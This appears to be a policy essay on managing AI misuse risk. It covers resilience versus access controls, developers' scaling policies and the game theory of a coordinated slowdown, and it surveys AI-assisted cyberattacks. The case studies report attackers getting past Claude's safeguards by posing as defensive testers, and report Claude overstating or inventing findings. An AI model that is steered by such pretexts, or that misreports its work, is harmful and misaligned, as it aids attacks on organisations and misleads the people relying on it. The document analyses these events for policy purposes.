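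The same stages apply to a biological attack, though Bernardi and colleagues do not work through one. If a model could guide a novice through laboratory work on a dangerous virus, its developer could remove much of its knowledge of virology, although they note that this would also hinder students and scientists who study disease. The developer could also slow the spread of the capability by giving full access only to vetted researchers.

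An attacker needs physical material to use the capability. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes synthesis as a natural place for a safeguard because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. However, AI-assisted design makes screening harder, because many systems have relied on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences.

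The first infections are the initial harm, and good ventilation and germicidal lighting in shared buildings could prevent some of them. The wider impact is the epidemic and the shortages that follow if people who supply food, water and power cannot work safely. Early detection, protective equipment for those workers and stockpiled medicines would limit that impact.

The framework identifies places to act but does not show that acting there works. Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about the merits of the measures in their examples. They want societies to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on capability and worry that readers will mistake it for a replacement.

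### Kapoor and Narayanan against extraordinary intervention

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may sell.

Kapoor and Narayanan use three criteria to judge how extraordinary an intervention is. The first is whether it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, particularly when a less restrictive remedy exists. The second is whether the burden falls on those who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product somebody else might misuse. The third is whether the government bypasses the normal democratic process through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these criteria an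 intervention meets, the stronger the justification they require.

By these criteria, the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models was fairly extraordinary. Officials acted on an anticipated harm, placed the burden on Anthropic and its customers, and imposed the restriction through a private letter. But they relied on existing export-control powers, so the order was less of a departure than an emergency decree would have been. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release much milder and think it could give defenders useful time. They also call export controls on chips modest, but doubt that these can keep dangerous capabilities from the public, because they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier.

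Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly that controls on access to AI would escalate. To keep denying access as models become cheaper, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even customers' access to models on company servers. That would probably require licences for new releases. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls where they would stop, and whether they would also restrict the movement of researchers between countries. They add that AI will not be the last dual-use digital technology, so the new powers might become permanent.

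Advocates of building resilience cite encryption as one precedent. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government feared that it would help criminals hide their communications, so it imposed export controls, proposed giving itself built-in access and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

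Automated bug-finding is another precedent. Programs called fuzzers feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into software to see what makes it fail, and for years they have searched for vulnerabilities at a scale no human could match. Attackers could download them as easily as anyone else, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems and put the tools to better use. Fuzzers therefore became a core part of cyberdefence without extraordinary intervention.

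The encryption case shows how much a government can lose by restricting a useful technology, but it is weak evidence about attack tools because encryption mainly protects its users. The bug-finding case is a closer comparison, but a person usually has to turn the flaws a fuzzer finds into attacks, whereas the AI agents Chan describes write attack code themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful. Teenagers once brought down major shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and want public investment in testing these institutions' defences.

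Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments mostly do not pay for resilience, despite its usefulness. A resilience programme needs legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies and a way to warn thousands of organisations quickly. American government does this badly because it has accumulated so many procedures and points at which someone can block a decision. A restriction on AI companies, by contrast, may need only an order from the executive branch, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan think this convenience is dangerous. If a country relied mainly on denial, one breakthrough in cheaper training could undo its protection when it had built little else.

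The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political effort from upgrading cyber infrastructure. But restricting access and building resilience need not compete. A 2026 article in Lawfare treats the period after the June restrictions as a chance for the US government to hire technical staff, build resilience against new kinds of misuse and standardise how it evaluates open models.

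### Resilience has its own collective-action problem

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires action by far more people and organisations than nonproliferation does. This is awkward because supporters of resilience criticise nonproliferation for needing too much coordination. A power company benefits from paying for better security, but it does not bear the full cost of a blackout. A DNA company that screens carefully may lose a customer to a competitor that does not, and Esvelt noted in 2022 that some suppliers did not belong to the industry group that screens orders. Action may be slow even when the evidence is clear. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

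Toner replies that state and local governments, companies and individuals can all do useful work without waiting for an international agreement. This argument is strong for measures whose benefits grow with each participant. If 60% of hospitals have offline backups, an attack on hospitals does less damage than if none do. It is weaker for measures such as DNA screening, where an attacker can look for the least careful supplier. In general, measures that limit damage after an attack depend less on full participation than measures that deny attackers something they need.

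Governments can also use their buying power. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers with robust screening. This gives suppliers who want that business a reason to screen, but the rule does not cover privately funded researchers.

Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, treat the danger as an externality, a harm that, like pollution, falls on people other than the buyer and seller. They suggest a global tax on AI products that rises with each product's measured contribution to the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers could offset part of the cost by funding or building defensive tools, and responsible countries and firms could form a club with trade benefits. The proposal would give companies a reason to pay for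 protection that mostly helps others. But Pan and Cheng accept that these risks may be impossible to quantify exactly, and many governments would have to agree to a global tax.

Better measurement could at least show which countries are falling behind. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators such as how quickly organisations install patches, how many cybersecurity professionals a country has and how large its medical stockpiles are. These are easier to measure than the probability of an attack, though a large stockpile may not contain the supplies that are needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the difficulty of preparing for unknown incidents among the main challenges for resilience, along with gaps in putting plans into practice.

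### Biological defences are harder to distribute

Software is an unusually favourable case for defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that many programs install updates automatically. Physical systems can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks building by building. Some viruses have no good defence to distribute; Shevlane and Dafoe's example is HIV, which still has no vaccine.

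Even an effective vaccine may come too late. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Esvelt said that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected about a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. A vaccine approved and delivered in 100 days would have come too late to prevent those infections, and a virus released in several airports at once would spread even faster. This is a serious problem for any strategy that responds to a particular biological threat only after it appears.

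Esvelt proposes installing defences that do not depend on knowing the virus in advance. Sequencing all the genetic material in samples from airports and aircraft could reveal any unfamiliar organism that was spreading rapidly. He estimates that a comprehensive system would cost a couple of billion dollars a year. He also wants governments to stockpile reliable respirators for the workers who keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare going. He estimates that these workers make up roughly a tenth of the US population, and expects the equipment and its distribution to cost less than $300 per person.

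Germicidal light is the protection that would need the least public cooperation. Ultraviolet light at 200 to 230 nanometres kills viruses and bacteria but does not appear to penetrate the outer layers of human skin and eyes, so overhead lamps could clean the air while people used the room. Esvelt notes that common infections cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or around $2,000 per worker, so employers might buy the lamps to reduce sick leave. This would ease the collective-action problem, because each buyer would benefit even if no attack ever came.

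The lamps were far from ready when Esvelt wrote in 2022. There were few safety studies, and nobody had tested how well the lamps reduced transmission among people. Existing lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres, and the cheaper LEDs he hoped for needed to become at least 50 times more efficient. He also thought the existing lamps alone would probably fail against a new virus as contagious as measles. Researching the lamps, running safety trials and installing them in millions of buildings will take much longer than the 12 months in the water utilities example.

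Esvelt therefore combines resilience with denial. Until reliable defences are in place, he wants universal DNA screening and an international agreement against experiments that identify viruses that could cause pandemics. Toner's limited delays and Bernardi and colleagues' support for controls on capability are compatible with this approach. For software that organisations can patch quickly, a delay of a few months may be enough. Biological defences could take years to build, so the case for restricting access in the meantime is much stronger.

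## The case for staying ahead and the case for slowing down together

Denying access and building resilience both take the speed of AI development as given. Helen Toner's limited delay holds back a model that already exists, and DNA screening deals with what people do with one. But developers also choose how fast to build the next model. Many who worry about the dangers think they should build it before less careful rivals do. Some of them, along with others, want everyone to slow down together.

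### Why careful developers want the lead

People who argue for staying ahead assume that someone will build the next dangerous capability whatever one careful company does, and that attackers will eventually get it. Defenders need a model about as good as the attackers' to find the flaws they would exploit, and only a developer at the frontier can supply one. That developer can also study how the model misbehaves before similar models spread, and governments are more likely to listen to a company at the frontier. On this view, a careful company that stops would give up these advantages without preventing the capability from being built.

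In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If so, an organisation defending itself with last year's model could be highly vulnerable. This argument for staying ahead is weaker for biology, because respirators, germicidal lamps and genetic sequencing at airports do not depend on having the best model.

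People apply the same reasoning to countries. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead in AI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports a similar warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that authoritarian governments could overtake the United States with stronger models.

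But every developer can make this argument. If five companies each believe they are the careful one, all five will race, and at least some of them will be wrong. The argument also assumes that the leader will use some of its lead to work on safety, because a company that stays six months ahead but never uses that time gives defenders very little.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic later summarised this as "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

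Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

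The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is easiest to see for models that could help an expert team make new biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights would not make even well-resourced attackers more likely to cause such harm. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to an attack.

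Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons in its post announcing the new version. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

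Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to speed up AI research dramatically. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

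That leaves out a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that people who worry about the weakest link fear most. Anthropic may still pause in that case, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), but rivals can rely on that freedom much less than on a promise. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because others pose similar risks, it must publish its comparison with them and get explicit approval from its board and from the trust that oversees the company. Outsiders can then examine the reasoning, but they can't overrule the decision.

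Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", but it withdrew the promise because it thought the situation likely. That is understandable for a company that does not want to break its word later, but if every developer lowers its commitments because it expects the others to be careless, that expectation becomes more likely to come true.

### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

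The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a narrower exception for cases where another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it says, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

OpenAI sets itself three further conditions. It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" while sharing information to support that claim.

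The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use an equally capable model without them. Strict safeguards still hinder legitimate users, for example when the model refuses a vaccine researcher's question. But being more protective than the least careful developer can be a low standard. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 60% and still be more protective. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent this.

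Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, object to that discretion. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions, but the chief executive helped to lead that committee when the paper was written. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework allows him to deploy more dangerous systems, "especially if other AI developers do so". They examined what the document permits, which may differ from what OpenAI would do. The framework may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

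OpenAI once proposed a different way to end a race. Its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This would remove one competitor, but the commitment does not cover a leader that OpenAI considers careless.

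### Why others want to slow down

The case for slowing down draws on Toner's point about falling costs, because an advance at the frontier also helps attackers once it becomes cheap. Much defensive work also takes a fixed amount of time. Even if models improve twice as fast, a hospital cannot replace its old equipment twice as fast.

If new dangerous capabilities arrived every eight months instead of every four, a country that needed a year to build each defence would be building one or two at a time instead of three. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said in an interview that Axios quotes that developers may have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

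Supporters disagree about when a slowdown would do most good. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes one commentator who thinks a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but that six extra months might be decisive now because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster. This reasoning favours saving a slowdown until AI can help with safety research, but if people wait for the ideal moment, development may already be moving too fast to stop.

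### What the proposals ask for

Some supporters of "the pause" want only preparation and others want a ban, though people often speak of it as one proposal.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026 and signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, is among the mildest proposals for slowing down together. The signatories warn that automating AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

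Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. The signers are unusually senior but a small minority of staff. A rough count that Mowshowitz reproduces, with employee numbers from LinkedIn, puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

OpenAI had already called for an international body in June. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes the company as wanting the world to be able to take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". OpenAI later suggested a rule for when to slow down. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI Is Ready to Give Up Superintelligence If Humanity Cannot Control It* (in Ukrainian), leading developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. The first requirement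 would be that people can adequately monitor the system's behaviour. Because the rule would apply to every leading developer, a cautious one would not lose business by following it. How much the rule would slow development would depend on how quickly developers could show that their safeguards were adequate.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) asks for action sooner. The news agency ANI summarises its three steps as outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but it could not take the other two steps alone. An agreement between competitors to slow down may also break competition law, a problem one OpenAI employee raised when signing the July letter. The essay is compatible with Amodei's wish to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian governments,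 because a country with a lead can slow down somewhat without losing it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls in an open letter for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The letter had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The ban would leave most present uses of AI unaffected.

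The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a treaty. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI applications. The institute accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

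MIRI's Nate Soares, whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, thinks the July letter understates the danger. He argues that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He also thinks the security measures and oversight that the signers hope to strengthen would be useless against a superintelligence that could improve itself. Someone who expects attackers to misuse AI but does not expect AI to escape control could therefore support the letter and reject MIRI's treaty.

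These international proposals differ from a national halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States and ban related exports. The objection to one country stopping alone applies fully to that bill.

### Two games

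Axios calls the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, but when both continue, they end up worse off than if both had restrained themselves. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or continue. In each cell below, A's payoff comes before B's, and higher numbers are better.

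| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by holding back. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by holding back. A therefore continues either way, and so does B. Each gets 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

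Now suppose both sides come to believe that continued development could cause a catastrophe that would hurt them equally, whoever caused it. Let *D* be the expected loss, and subtract it wherever at least one side continues. With *D* = 2, the payoffs become:

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. A now gets 3 if both hold back and only 2 if it races ahead alone. But if B races, A still does better by racing, so two developers who both want to stop may keep going because neither trusts the other to stop.

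The amount of trust they need depends on how dangerous they think the race is. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *q*, A's expected payoff from restraint is higher when

*q* > 1/*D*.

If *D* = 2, A needs to be more than 50% confident that B will hold back. If *D* = 4, 25% is enough, but if *D* = 1.25, A needs to be more than 80% confident. If *D* is 1 or less, no amount of confidence is enough, because the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

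Verification can help by making A more confident that B is complying, which raises *q*, and by making cheating less profitable. If inspectors caught a cheat early enough for the other side to resume work, the gain from racing ahead alone might fall from 4 to 2 in the original table. Restraint would then be the best reply to restraint even if neither side feared a catastrophe.

Axios describes a situation in which everyone may be safer slowing down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both games, which differ in whether a company would keep its word if it could get ahead by breaking it. The July letter is some evidence of an assurance game, since people at several competing companies say they want the option of a joint slowdown. But it is easy to ask for tools that nobody has yet built. The temptation to continue is also large, because by Axios's account roughly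 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Anthropic's promise to match the precautions of careful competitors is what a player in an assurance game would offer.

The second table assumes that one developer racing is as dangerous as two. If each side instead loses 2 when one developer races and 4 when both do, A gets −2 by stopping alone and −3 if both continue, so A should stop regardless of what B does. Anthropic's case for continuing rests on the belief that the world may become more dangerous when a careful developer leaves the race. Much of the dispute is about whether such a departure would reduce the danger or increase it.

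### What a lead is worth

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 to 1, which is subtracted from that capability. The team with the most capability left wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

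Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

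*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A longer lead also reduces the chance of disaster, which supports the case for staying ahead. But if export controls lengthened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

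Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger tends to grow as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has reason to take bigger risks. Inspections that revealed who was winning, without an agreement to limit the race, could therefore make the race more dangerous. The model assumes a single prize, a single winner and a disaster caused by the winner's own AI, so it leaves out threats such as a terrorist who steals an AI system or downloads an open one.

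### Would a slowdown spare the reckless?

Critics object that only careful actors would obey an agreement to slow down. The Washington Free Beacon editorial compares a slowdown to unilateral disarmament and cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired the bomb since. The editorial credits American security guarantees, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own. It adds that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, so a treaty to keep such tools from spreading would come too late.

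The nuclear record is more mixed than this suggests, because only four more countries have become nuclear powers in more than half a century. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and later withdrew. These cases support the critics' point that a treaty does not bind those who refuse it, but their small number also suggests that most countries that accept such limits keep to them.

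Advocates answer that they are proposing a joint slowdown. The signers of the July letter ask for international tools because they accept that no company can safely slow down by itself. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who signed, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start. Defenders could keep the models they already have, so no government would have to give up its security tools. A slowdown could also delay a more capable successor to the model used against Taiwan, though it could not recall that model.

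How much a pause by the leading companies would delay attackers depends on where the attackers' models come from. Suppose the leaders would reach a dangerous capability on 1 January 2028 and open-weight developers would match it eight months later. If the leaders paused for a year and the open-weight developers worked independently, those developers would still reach it on 1 September 2028, four months before the leaders. Attackers would get the capability on the same day as before, and defenders would lose the eight months in which only a few companies had it. If the open-weight developers mostly copied the leaders, their model would arrive a year later and defenders would gain that year.

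Copying the leaders may help followers keep up. Willison reports that Amodei wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. But nobody knows how long followers would take without a leader to copy, and they would have more reason to do their own research if the leaders stopped. A slowdown that covered capable open-weight developers would avoid this problem, which is why China's participation matters so much.

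Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks an enforceable agreement is politically untenable at present. The United States sees no reason to limit its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Counting chips and measuring their use might expose less confidential information than examining the models themselves, but would still require some inspection. Chatham House thinks lasting international rules may come only after a crisis. Governments would then want to act within weeks, but could do so only if someone had already worked out how to check that the other side had stopped.

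## What AI has added to states, organisations and individuals

The urgency of a slowdown, tighter access or better defences depends partly on how much AI already helps attackers. Reports of AI-assisted attacks are common, but few measure this uplift. Measuring it requires a comparison with what the same attacker would have done without AI, and security companies see only the attack that happened.

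The number of attempts can also be a misleading measure of harm. Suppose a criminal group attacks 20 companies a month by hand and breaks into four. With AI, it attacks 400 and breaks into 20. Its success rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, but it has five times as many victims from 20 times as many attempts. Not every break-in causes harm, since an intruder may find nothing worth stealing.

### State hackers

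In early 2024, AI was mostly a convenience for hackers. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had yet seen attackers use it in a particularly novel way. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) gives the example of Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group that asked language models about publicly reported vulnerabilities because this was quicker than researching them by hand.

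A more ambitious case came to light in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. According to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a small number of them.

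Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. They got past Claude's safeguards partly by telling the model it was doing a defensive test for a security firm.

AI can do a large share of the work in an operation without providing a large uplift. If an operation used to take 100 hours of human labour and AI now does 90% of it, the same staff can run ten operations instead of one. If AI does 80%, they can run five. If AI does 90% but staff spend ten hours checking its results for each operation, they can also run only five. These figures don't measure whether any single operation is more likely to succeed.

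GTG-1002 had to spend real effort checking Claude's work. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. Dan Goodin's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), in Ars Technica, quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who could not see why attackers would get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Others compared the AI to decades-old hacking toolkits, which made attackers more efficient without making attacks much more severe. The group had relied mainly on common open-source tools, and few of its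 attacks worked. Security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder and check Anthropic's account.

The lack of published traces is the most serious of these criticisms, because only Anthropic could see what Claude had done, and it also sells Claude to defenders. Tentler's doubt about the models' ability looks weaker now, because AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. But Anthropic itself reported only a small number of successes, which suggests that the campaign was more impressive as automation than as espionage.

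### Storm-0940

More parties were able to examine the next large case. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source program whose AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are trial attacks normally made with the target's permission. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegation.

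Part of the campaign failed completely. Between 10 and 14 October, the attackers tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes. Account lockouts, an old and simple defence, stopped almost 98% of the activity.

The attackers did much better with stolen credentials. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computer systems, and its customers had already given some of its applications access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. With the applications' credentials, the attackers could sign in as the applications without any employee's password. They tried this on more than 2,250 tenants, the separate accounts that organisations hold in Microsoft's cloud. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked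 Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) makes clear that 2,900 attempts a minute was the peak rate of the failed password guessing, though some news reports give it as the rate of these sign-in attempts.

It is uncertain how many of the 2,250 the attackers got into. Tom's Hardware reports a separate count by Huntress, a security firm, which saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins at more than 300. Microsoft gave no total. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the targeting failed but that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". In several cases this took less than three hours.

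The harm is harder to establish. ConnectWise had to take several cloud services offline, including a backup service, and needed days to restore them. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) says Storm-0940's main aim is to steal data, but Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean the attackers had stolen data. Some damage may also come later. In one tenant, the attackers created new credentials valid until 2028, and ConnectWise's chief executive warned that its repairs would not remove access the attackers had already set up in customers' systems.

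Storm-0940's aims and many of its methods predate its use of AI. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) shows that the group was already guessing passwords, abusing internet-facing systems, and targeting governments, think tanks, law firms and defence companies. Microsoft says AI agents let such groups scale their operations "exponentially", but it gives no measurement of how fast Storm-0940 worked before it used them.

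Some of the speed may have come from ordinary automation. Huntress noticed that the attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which looked to its analysts like "a script working from a target list". Such scripts predate language models. AI agents would have been more useful after the sign-in, when an intruder has to explore an unfamiliar system and decide what to do next. The most valuable step was the theft of ConnectWise's credentials, and nobody has established how it happened. AI added a great deal to this campaign if ARTEX found the way in, but if the group stole the credentials by its usual methods, AI mostly helped it to use them quickly.

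### Criminal groups

Criminal gangs carry out the large majority of the world's cyberattacks, according to AP's (2025) report on Microsoft's annual review of digital threats. Cheap, wide-ranging attacks suit criminals especially well because a gang can make money from any poorly defended company, whereas a spy usually needs a particular target.

In February 2026, Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, reported in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited technical skill had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers used commercial AI services to help plan the attacks and write the tools. They looked for firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, so they did not need any new vulnerability.

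The attackers then moved deeper into some victims' networks, stole collections of passwords and targeted backup systems, as criminals often do before encrypting a victim's files and demanding payment. But when they met well-defended systems, they tended to give up and look for easier ones.

Amazon thought that operating on this scale would once have taken a larger and more skilled team. *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices*, by Arete, a company that responds to cyberattacks, concludes more modestly that AI improves efficiency at scale but does not replace technical skill. They can both be right, because AI seems to have given an unskilled attacker the reach of a bigger group without the ability to defeat good security. That reach is valuable to a criminal because thousands of organisations have poor security.

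An earlier case gives better evidence of direct harm. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and then threatened to publish it. Claude helped to choose which data to take, work out how much each victim could pay and write the demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. The criminal therefore used AI for more than breaking in. A gang might once have needed one person to read through the stolen financial records and another to negotiate.

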